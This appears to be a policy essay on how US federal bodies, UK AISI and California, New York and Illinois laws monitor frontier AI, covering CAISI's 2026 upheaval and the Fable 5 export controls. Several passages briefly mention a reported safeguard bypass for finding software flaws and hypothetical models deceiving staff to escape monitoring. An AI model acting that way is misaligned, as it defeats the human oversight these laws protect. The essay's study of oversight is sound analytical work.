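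Monitoring rarely creates that problem. A state that tests a released model or reads a company's report doesn't change how the company trained the model. The paperwork can also be light. Winter and Bullock estimated that the abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Sending the same email to fifty states would be a nuisance, and if it described how a company protected its models, thieves would have more chances to steal that information. Winter and Bullock think that most states can't yet store such details securely and would have little use for them. These are good reasons to send the most sensitive reports only to the federal government, but they don't apply to information that companies publish anyway.

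The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that displacing state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it can't show what a few states' reporting rules cost.

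#### Who decides how much risk to accept

Ball and Rozenshtein thought the most fundamental problem with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, was that one state might set the balance between risk and benefit for everyone. When they wrote, the bill would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their largest models could not cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. A company that couldn't promise this might have withheld a model from the whole country, even though most Americans can't vote in California.

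This objection is strong against state laws that decide whether a company may release a model, but much weaker against laws that only require information. SB 53 lets developers set their own risk thresholds, so it leaves most of the balance between risk and benefit to them. Egan and colleagues reported that Ball himself, after working on AI policy in the White House, called SB 53 "ultimately a kind of victory for sane, reasonable voices". If neither Congress nor any state decides how much risk is acceptable, the companies will. Most of them are also in California, and voters in Vermont do not elect their directors.

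#### What would replace the states' work

Ball and Rozenshtein suggested that Congress's inaction might have been deliberate. A bipartisan group of senators examined catastrophic risks from AI in 2024 and mostly recommended research spending and the enforcement of existing laws. Neither major presidential candidate was proposing to regulate models. This reading is less convincing now that the government has forced a model off the market. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have blocked most state AI laws for years.

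Both sides worry about decisions that are hard to reverse. Ball and Rozenshtein thought Congress should act early because companies plan their investments years ahead, and a bad state law could send the industry in the wrong direction. Winter and Bullock think Congress should wait because it passes so few laws that a ban on state regulation would probably stay in place long after people saw it was a mistake. Winter and Bullock's argument is stronger, because a state can repeal its own bad law and Congress can override it, but only Congress or the courts could lift a federal ban.

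Egan and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, agree that monitoring for national security risks is a federal job. But they warn that displacing state laws without a strong federal framework would leave critical gaps in national security.

#### Separating development from use

Frazier would leave states in charge of how people use AI within their borders, as would Ball and Rozenshtein. Ball and Rozenshtein concede that the line between regulating a model and regulating its use is not always clear. For example, Texas prohibits developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Bullock thinks a federal ban on state laws about AI development would almost certainly displace that rule, although few people would call the rule an attempt to set national policy on frontier AI.

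#### Where Bullock stands

Bullock shows that someone can accept the whole case for central capacity and still oppose excluding the states. He called the Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because for three years it would block state laws that specifically regulate AI development. He expects states to pass stronger laws in that time as the risks become harder to deny. Keith reported that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia made a similar complaint about a three-year ban at the December panel, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

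Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, in which Congress replaced the state laws on catastrophic risk with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He and Winter describe the California and New York laws as a second-best option until Congress provides something better, and he doesn't think the states are better monitors. He also wants Congress to create federal powers even if the current administration neglects them. If such a law displaced the state laws as soon as it passed, companies could stop reporting to California before the federal government was ready to read their reports.

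## How the American and British central bodies have performed

The United States and Britain each have a central body that tests frontier models, CAISI and UK AISI respectively, so the case for central capacity can now be compared with their records. Both have recruited capable people and persuaded developers to let them examine unreleased models. They differ much more in what they publish and in how much attention the rest of government pays them.

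### Expertise and access

CAISI is small, but Transformer reported that many people consider its technical staff some of the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, told reporters in June 2026 that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing. Lehane had a reason to praise CAISI, because the government was giving its security agencies a bigger part in testing and analysts thought developers might worry that those agencies would slow their releases.

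UK AISI's larger staff lets it study more dangers at once. Both bodies work in a field whose methods are still immature. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking.

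The two bodies have similar access. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement does not break down the hours by tester or name the American agency involved.

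Both bodies get this access through voluntary agreements, so neither can compel a developer to keep cooperating. CAISI's parent agency had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release, but these did not provide for public reporting and left out some frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

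### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's work survived a change of president fairly well. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, its main role seemed to stay about the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The following year was much less stable:

- In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, said that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him.
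- In May White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times. Removing the announcement did not necessarily end the agreements.
- In June administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security. CAISI went on testing models internally.
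- On 20 July the Commerce Department said that Fall had resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting head.
- On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

Fall's departure may not have been a protest or a dismissal. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November. If Fall was only filling in, the government had gone seven months without permanently replacing Burns.

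### What the November report established

On 8 November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* described CAISI as having no leader and no longer publishing. The vacancy is well established, since the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure. Several news reports support the claim that CAISI stopped publishing, and members of Congress began asking about it in August.

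The headline claim has thinner support. It relies on two anonymous former government officials, who described the reporting as informal. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. The story gives no example of anyone changing a test result, which critics of the arrangement fear.

The October report about the three officials relied on different sources, a White House official and a senior Commerce official, according to CNA. The two stories therefore support each other on the White House's growing control, but they describe different arrangements, and neither shows that CAISI as a whole has left the Commerce Department.

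The White House official said the move was meant to improve coordination, because problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. This is a reasonable argument, since a testing unit isn't much use if the president's advisers never read its results. Defenders of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

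But the same report weakens the argument. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to manage CAISI jointly with him. If they accepted, the White House already had a large role in running CAISI when the coordination problems arose. The three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and Cairncross was among those who had told CAISI to stop publishing. The move could help the White House hear CAISI's findings sooner, and could also make it easier for the White House to withhold them from everyone else.

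### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In June the government had to decide a technical question urgently, which is the situation that supporters of central capacity have in mind. On 12 June Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

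A warning from a private American company apparently prompted the letter. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, which relied on press reports for this point, the company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The method supposedly let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

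Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the letter gave no details, and that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could also find these flaws, without any trick to get past their safeguards. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account needed checking, but the public had no government assessment to check it against because officials had told CAISI at about the same time to stop publishing.

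CAISI's own tests had little influence on the order, although Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. Transformer also found that CAISI played only a minor part in delaying and then approving OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company first released to a small group of partners at the government's request.

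On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the company had agreed to add new guardrails and classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Within three weeks, the government had withdrawn two models from the market and accepted a technical fix. Publishing CAISI's findings would have let outsiders judge whether the models had needed withdrawing and whether the fix was adequate.

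### The National Security Agency's separate role

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave the most important testing decision to another agency. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, works as follows:

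1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the creation of classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the White House, CISA and others.
3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
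4. The government and the developer choose together which partners get the model early.

Nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so the NSA can put a model in the covered category but can't use the order to stop its release. The letter to Anthropic relied on export control law instead.

The order does not mention CAISI, but it requires the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Department, which acts through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. This gives NIST a small but definite role. An earlier draft had left NIST out of this part, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

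There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which understands cyberattacks and can keep test questions secret. But the order covers only cyber abilities, which leaves someone else to test a model's knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. Some administration officials also complained that the order gave a new group cybersecurity work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times.

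A national government can therefore lose economies of scale when its own agencies duplicate work, even if the states add no duplication. If the NSA and CAISI each build cyber tests, hire specialists and protect the same unreleased models, taxpayers pay many of the fixed costs twice. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds and did not make clear which organisations should do which technical work. It also warned that voluntary testing could miss dangers if major developers refused to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow or the review was too short. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could also attract attackers.

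Outsiders can't tell how well the government has dealt with these problems. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on restricting advanced models, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records of the White House's unpublished testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

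### What UK AISI has found and who hears about it

UK AISI has continued to publish its research. Its 2026 studies of token limits help evaluators judge whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the test allowed it too few tokens. Its reports on simulated attacks let governments without a laboratory follow how quickly models are getting better at hacking.

Developers also credit UK AISI in their system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered. Neither card listed any that CAISI had discovered, although the two bodies have an agreement to share research and testing.

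The two system cards are useful evidence about UK AISI because they include problems the institute found before release. They are weaker evidence against CAISI, because companies decide what to put in their system cards and CAISI may have reported problems privately or in classified form. Two cards are also a very small sample.

Within the British government, UK AISI contributes to the work of regulators and has a partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director. These links make it likely that UK AISI's findings reach people who can act on them, but they don't show how often the findings have changed a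 decision.

### Money, legal authority or politics

UK AISI has roughly six to eight times CAISI's funding, depending on the estimate. That probably explains why it can employ more specialists and run more tests, and perhaps some of the difference in the system cards. But CAISI stopped publishing in June even though its budget did not fall then, and a larger budget would not have kept Burns in his job or made the president's advisers read the test results before they withdrew Anthropic's models.

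Legal authority does not explain the difference well either, because neither body can force a developer to submit a model or delay its release. In June the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, did have a legal power strong enough to take a model off the market. More power for CAISI might have helped, but so would a simple rule requiring officials to consider its findings before using their existing powers.

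Political independence is the explanation that best fits the timing. Within about two months, White House officials removed CAISI's director, had it take down an announcement and told it to stop publishing. Yet UK AISI isn't strictly independent of politicians either, since it is part of a government department and one of its leaders advises the prime minister. A testing body can evidently work close to political power and still publish if the government allows it, as the British government has.

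The two governments may also have different incentives. Most frontier developers are American, so a bad result from UK AISI usually embarrasses a foreign company, while CAISI reports on companies whose success President Trump treats as a national goal. Comparing only two countries cannot rule out that these incentives explain the difference. If they do, a British government with several frontier developers of its own might be less willing to publish.

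Congress has considered giving CAISI a more secure position. Transformer reported that H.R. 9363 would write the unit into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST, to another Commerce Department office or a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with testing for danger. The Energy Department also has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

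Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But these departments all answer to the same president, so moving CAISI would not by itself protect its reports. A law would have to specify when CAISI must publish, what it may keep secret and who, if anyone, can overrule it.

### What the halt means for states

Suppose that in early 2026 a small state sensibly decided to save money by using CAISI's free published assessments instead of hiring its own AI testers. By mid-June the assessments had stopped, and the state would have needed many months to recruit people and buy its own tests while developers kept releasing models.

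Officials said the halt would last while the government implemented the executive order. The White House finished the testing framework in early August, but CAISI still wasn't publishing in November. Some of its work reaches the public through partners, such as the DualChem chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October. States can read those results, but they can't count on partners to publish future results.

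The executive order does not fill the gap. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its section on classified tests provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but doesn't mention states. A state could therefore receive a powerful model to defend its hospitals' computers without seeing what the NSA had learned about that model.

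For now, Vermont's best free sources on AI models are the developers' own reports and UK AISI's publications. State officials may learn more about a Californian company's model from the British government than from the US federal government. But UK AISI chooses its tests to suit British ministers, who have no duty to keep Vermont informed.

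## What California, New York and Illinois can monitor

A state that gets no results from federal testers can still require developers to report to it directly. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that does this. None of these laws requires the state to test models itself, which would cost far more than collecting reports.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The table compares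 the texts of the three laws, using AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same thresholds as California |
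| Information required | Safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The same as New York, plus an annual independent audit |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and, for incidents and audits, the attorney general |
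| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Power to write rules | Only to recognise federal incident-reporting standards | General, including extra reporting duties | No general power in the act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same as New York |
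| Charge on large developers | None | A share of the law's running costs | A share of the law's running costs |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Levi and colleagues saw the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. The texts support the second description better, because most of the definitions and reporting duties match almost word for word. The laws differ mainly in how quickly a state learns of an incident, whether it can ask for more information, and who pays.

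Suppose a company learns in March 2027 that one of its models has probably deceived staff to escape their monitoring. If the event meets the legal definition of an incident, the company must tell New York's office and two Illinois bodies within 72 hours. California allows 15 days from when the company "discovers" the incident, which may be later than when it first has good reason to suspect one. All three states require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. The company could send almost the same paragraph to all of them, so the duplication adds very little work.

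All three laws give the state two of the four oversight tasks, information-gathering and enforcement, but only New York's also gives it broad power to write rules. California and Illinois have also centralised oversight within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago can't set up a competing system.

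### What companies must report, and what they can leave out

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A state can therefore see when a company weakens a promise and ask why.

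All three laws define a critical safety incident much more narrowly than the name suggests. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer would not have to tell any of the three states about a theft that had not yet caused such harm. A model that escapes its developer's control must also cause death or injury to count. If a model deceives its developer, that can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, so a year with few reports would not prove that little had gone wrong.

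All three laws require every frontier developer to report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers. A well-funded new company with less than $500 million in revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and owe nothing under these clauses. The attorney general would have to use another law to penalize it.

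The fines are small for large developers. A company with $2 billion in revenue would pay at most 0.05% of that revenue for a first violation. Bad publicity will probably worry such a company more than the fine, although a state could seek several penalties at once if the company broke several duties.

### New York's power to ask for more

California can do little about a vague framework, as Bullock's example of xAI showed. New York may do better, for two reasons.

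The first reason is a small difference in how the California and New York laws word their framework requirements, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* described the required frameworks as identical. Both cover the same ten topics, but California asks a company to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A court would have to decide how much detail is enough, but New York could at least argue that a few general sentences on each topic break the law. That would be harder to argue in California.

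New York's office can also write rules to carry out the law. It may consider requiring more information after an incident or making companies send it their frameworks directly. Suppose three companies report that a model deceived its developer, each giving only a date and a one-sentence explanation. New York could issue a rule requiring later reports to explain how the company found the problem and what it changed. California would have to ask companies to provide those details voluntarily or pass another law.

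New York gave up a stronger monitoring power before finalizing the RAISE Act. The original bill would have let the attorney general read a company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version moved oversight to the financial regulator and lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must explain each redaction where they safely can. The rulemaking clause mentions sending frameworks to the regulator's office but doesn't make clear whether the office could demand the redacted parts.

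New York's power also depends on how the state uses it. Its financial regulator knows how to examine companies and keep their information confidential, but it has to hire people who understand AI safety before it can write useful rules on the subject.

### Who pays for the state offices

New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) divides operating expenses, including indirect costs, among the developers. Illinois charges them for the estimated cost of the current year and any shortfall from earlier years. Neither law sets the amount or specifies whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares based on something like revenue.

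SB 53 has no such charge, so California's office has to find the money elsewhere, normally in the state budget. The legislature was more cautious about CalCompute, an expensive public computing cluster. The part of SB 53 that provides for planning it takes effect only if the legislature sets aside money, while the reporting duties took effect without that condition.

Suppose, for illustration, that New York's office employs ten people and costs $2 million a year, split equally among five large developers. Each would pay $400,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to be charged. A state could probably afford an office of this size even without charging developers.

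However, if all fifty states opened an office at the same price, the offices would together cost $100 million a year and would not test any models. Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI, the federal testing unit, needs about that much.

New York probably couldn't use its charge to pay for a laboratory either. The charge covers the cost of administering the duties in the act, and the act does not require the office to test anything. The companies' money helps New York read their reports, but the legislature would have to pay for most independent checks of those reports.

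### What the public can learn from California's first year

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so California has the longest record of the three states. Very little of that record is public, because incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports are all exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on employees' reports.

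Both reports will contain only anonymised, combined information. Anonymising is difficult with so few companies, because if the office described an unusual incident in any detail, people in the industry could probably guess which developer was responsible. The office must also leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or harm security, so the first report might be little more than a count.

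An enforcement case would be more visible, because the attorney general has to bring a civil action to recover a penalty. Until such a case or the first annual reports appear, the public can judge the law mainly by what companies publish. Companies published frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, so a published framework is weak evidence that the law changed a company's behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the company had published nothing before, or had improved its framework after a question from the state.

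The limited results reflect the legislature's choice. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" and said it was much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 still required audits when the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered it in August 2025, but the enacted version does not.

### Would Illinois's audits be too lenient?

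Bullock calls Illinois's audit provisions "well designed" but expects the auditors to be lenient and the state to struggle with the programme. He thinks that even good provisions need an agency able to administer them.

SB 315 contains more protection against a friendly auditor than this criticism might suggest:

- The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.
- The company may not make any part of the payment depend on the result.
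- The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents.
- The report must explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

But none of this stops a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Although the payment for each audit doesn't depend on its result, an auditor who charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years could lose $4 million of future work by being too strict in the first audit.

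SB 315 does not let Illinois reject poor auditors or make companies change auditors every few years. Its civil penalties apply to developers rather than careless auditors, so Bullock is right about this weakness.

A separate Illinois bill, *HB4705*, provides for audits of large frontier developers and lets the attorney general write rules. That power might not be enough without someone who knows what a good audit looks like.

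Bullock's claim that Illinois lacks the capacity to administer the system is harder to assess, because SB 315 requires so little of the state. The companies pay for the audits and the auditors do the technical work. The state receives a copy of each report and may sue if a company breaks the law. A few capable specialists could handle that work for a handful of developers. The state would have trouble with a more demanding job, such as deciding exactly how an auditor should check a company's tests for biological weapons risks.

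Even if an auditor is strict, the state has a right only to a redacted copy of the report, so it may not see the passage that explains a serious failure. The act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, though, which suggests the legislature thought the state might sometimes obtain one. Companies can also make auditors read sensitive documents on company premises and forbid them to take notes. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for anyone else to check an auditor's work.

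The audit is also narrow, checking only whether the company has substantially complied with the act's requirements, which include following its own framework. A company that set a low standard for itself and met it could pass. Under the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft that Bullock prefers, auditors would assess whether the company's precautions were adequate, though Bullock admits that the draft might not force a company to act on an unfavorable assessment. Illinois auditors have an easier question to answer, but if they find that a company has broken its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

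Company lobbyists and their allies have worried more about the number of audits than their quality. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, warned that if several states copied an early draft of the RAISE Act, developers would need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. New York later dropped its audit requirement, so this has not happened. If another state copied Illinois's law, one auditor could probably check compliance with both laws, since the frameworks cover the same topics.

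### Employees, complaints and subpoenas

Some of the best information about a company comes from its employees, and a state doesn't need a large budget to receive it. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. Bullock criticises the federal draft for leaving warnings about such dangers unprotected, because a company could create a serious risk while acting legally.

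California lets employees sue a company that punishes them for making a report. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

Both laws protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who worked on making a model faster and happened to see a safety team's results might have to rely on older, more general laws. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

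California protects reports to its own attorney general and to federal authorities, and most of the employees concerned live there. Illinois protects reports to its own officials, but an employee in San Francisco might not know how well an Illinois law would protect them from a Californian employer. SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. The clause that keeps employees' reports out of public records refers to section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Illinois should correct this because it could deter employees from reporting.

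Members of the public can report incidents in all three states. They are unlikely to see a model deceiving its developer's staff, but they might notice a dangerous model behaving differently from how the company publicly described it. State attorneys general also receive complaints about ordinary products, and repeated complaints about one chatbot could lead them to ask what the company knew.

None of the three laws creates a new subpoena power to help answer that question. Attorneys general commonly have subpoena powers under consumer protection law, and once they sue, they can demand relevant documents through the court. This can take months, and they usually need a reason for suspicion first. An employee's report could supply that reason, so the whistleblower rules are more useful combined with these powers than alone.

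### Meeting state duties through federal standards

All three laws let a developer satisfy some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has officially recognised. This could save money, because a company would prepare one report and the state could rely on the federal government to receive it, but the state could also lose access to the information.

California and New York would accept a federal standard in place of their own only for incident reporting. Companies would still have to publish their frameworks and send the states summaries of their internal risks. A company that reports incidents under the federal standard must send New York a copy of each report at the same time. California has no such requirement, so if it recognised a federal standard, it could stop receiving incident reports unless the federal government shared them.

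Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of the whole act, but on stricter conditions. The standard would have to match or exceed the state's requirements for incident reports and independent audits, and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. Congress has discussed such audits but hasn't enacted them. Like California, Illinois doesn't require copies of the federal reports. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would also have accepted a developer's agreement to follow the European Union's safety requirements.

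The recognised standard could even be a guidance document, which companies are normally free to ignore. Once a developer had chosen this option, failing to meet the guidance would break state law. A state could therefore enforce a federal standard that federal officials had no power to enforce. The state would still have to find out about the failure, and New York's copies would make that much easier.

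Federal agreements might also limit SB 53, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with CAISI counted as a contract and prohibited a company from revealing certain results, the company might argue that it could not report them to California either. A court might not agree, but California would be wise to find out what those agreements contain before it needs the information.

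### What a state can check without testing a model

Anyone can check whether a company published a report by the day it released a model. A state official can also check that the framework covers all ten topics and that the company explained any recent changes. These checks are simple, but they would catch a company that ignored the law or left an important part out of a document.

A state can learn more by comparing documents, such as a company's public claims with its confidential summaries of internal risks, or this year's framework with last year's. Officials can also ask an outside evaluator whether it did the work a company described. Illinois requires some of the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies and notice when one leaves out something its competitors include.

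A state can't easily tell from the outside whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it might not notice if a company wrongly decides that the law doesn't apply to it. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed statements, which could prompt a competitor or an employee to point out a missing name.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether the final version of every model could help someone make biological weapons. It then reports that it ran this test on a new model and found little risk, but an employee tells the attorney general that the company tested an earlier, weaker version. The attorney general could obtain the dates, the test records and the messages between staff, and might prove that the company broke its framework or made a false statement. The state would not need a biologist or a copy of the model to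 do so.

Suppose the company tested the final version, but with questions too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, and accurately reported a result it believed. Its documents would be consistent, an Illinois auditor could find that it had complied, and all three laws excuse a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. To discover the problem, the state would need someone to run a better test, or at least someone who knew enough to ask for one.

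## Why several monitors can be better than one

Having several monitors protects against mistakes. If a company tests its model for biological weapons knowledge with questions that are too easy, a monitor that relies on the company's test will miss the danger, but a second monitor with harder questions might find it. Several monitors can also serve people in different places who want to know different things about AI. States can try out different methods, and a company or interest group may find many authorities harder to control than one. Governments have to weigh these advantages against the savings from sharing fixed costs and the burden on developers of answering to several authorities.

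### Different places want different things

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates published what became known as the decentralisation theorem. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) restates it: governments should leave a public service to local authorities if centralising it would save no money and its effects stay within local borders. The theorem also assumes that a central government would provide the same level of service everywhere. A local authority could choose that level too, so decentralising can't make its residents worse off, and it helps them if they want a different level.

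Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, argued that a central government probably won't tailor its services to each place, though in principle it could, because it rarely knows what people in each place want and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give one area more than another. He recommended giving each service to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both the service's benefits and its costs, but as a guideline, not a firm principle.

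Many uses of AI fit this guideline. A farming state might want to know whether chatbots give sound advice about pesticides, while a state with a housing shortage might care more about the software landlords use to choose tenants. These tests need only a released product and some local knowledge, so a central monitor wouldn't save much money by running them. It might not run them at all, since it would have only one budget and one list of priorities.

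Catastrophic risks are different because an engineered pathogen would not stop at a state border. Koethenbuerger's model shows how much this matters. Two states each spend money on a public service, which here could be monitoring. If state i spends g_i and its neighbour spends g_j, the monitoring that benefits state i is

G_i = g_i + αg_j

where α is the share of the neighbour's spending that also helps state i. A state acting alone stops spending when another dollar would bring its own residents less than a dollar of benefit, and it ignores what its neighbour would have gained. A central government counts the benefits to both states but has to spend the same amount in each.

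Suppose that each doubling of G brings the same extra benefit, and that one state values monitoring one and a half times as much as the other. Central provision is then better once α passes about 0.23. If one state values monitoring twice as much, the threshold rises to about 0.43. For a pathogen, α is roughly 1. As α approaches 1, central provision is better however much the two states differ in how they value monitoring.

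Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe another model in which residents also disagree within each community. The result is still that local provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision when they are strong.

Testing frontier models for catastrophic risks therefore fails both of Oates's conditions. The harm crosses borders, and centralising the work saves money because so many of its costs are fixed. People may still disagree about how much of this risk to accept, but a cautious state can't protect itself on its own. A federal minimum would still let it pay for extra monitoring if it thinks Washington does too little. Weinberg takes this position in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, where he strongly opposes preemption but wants Congress to set a minimum for threats to human survival, national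 security and harms that cross borders.

### States as laboratories

In 1932 Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a "single courageous State" could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Keith reported that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia made the same comparison at the December panel, calling the states "laboratories of democracy".

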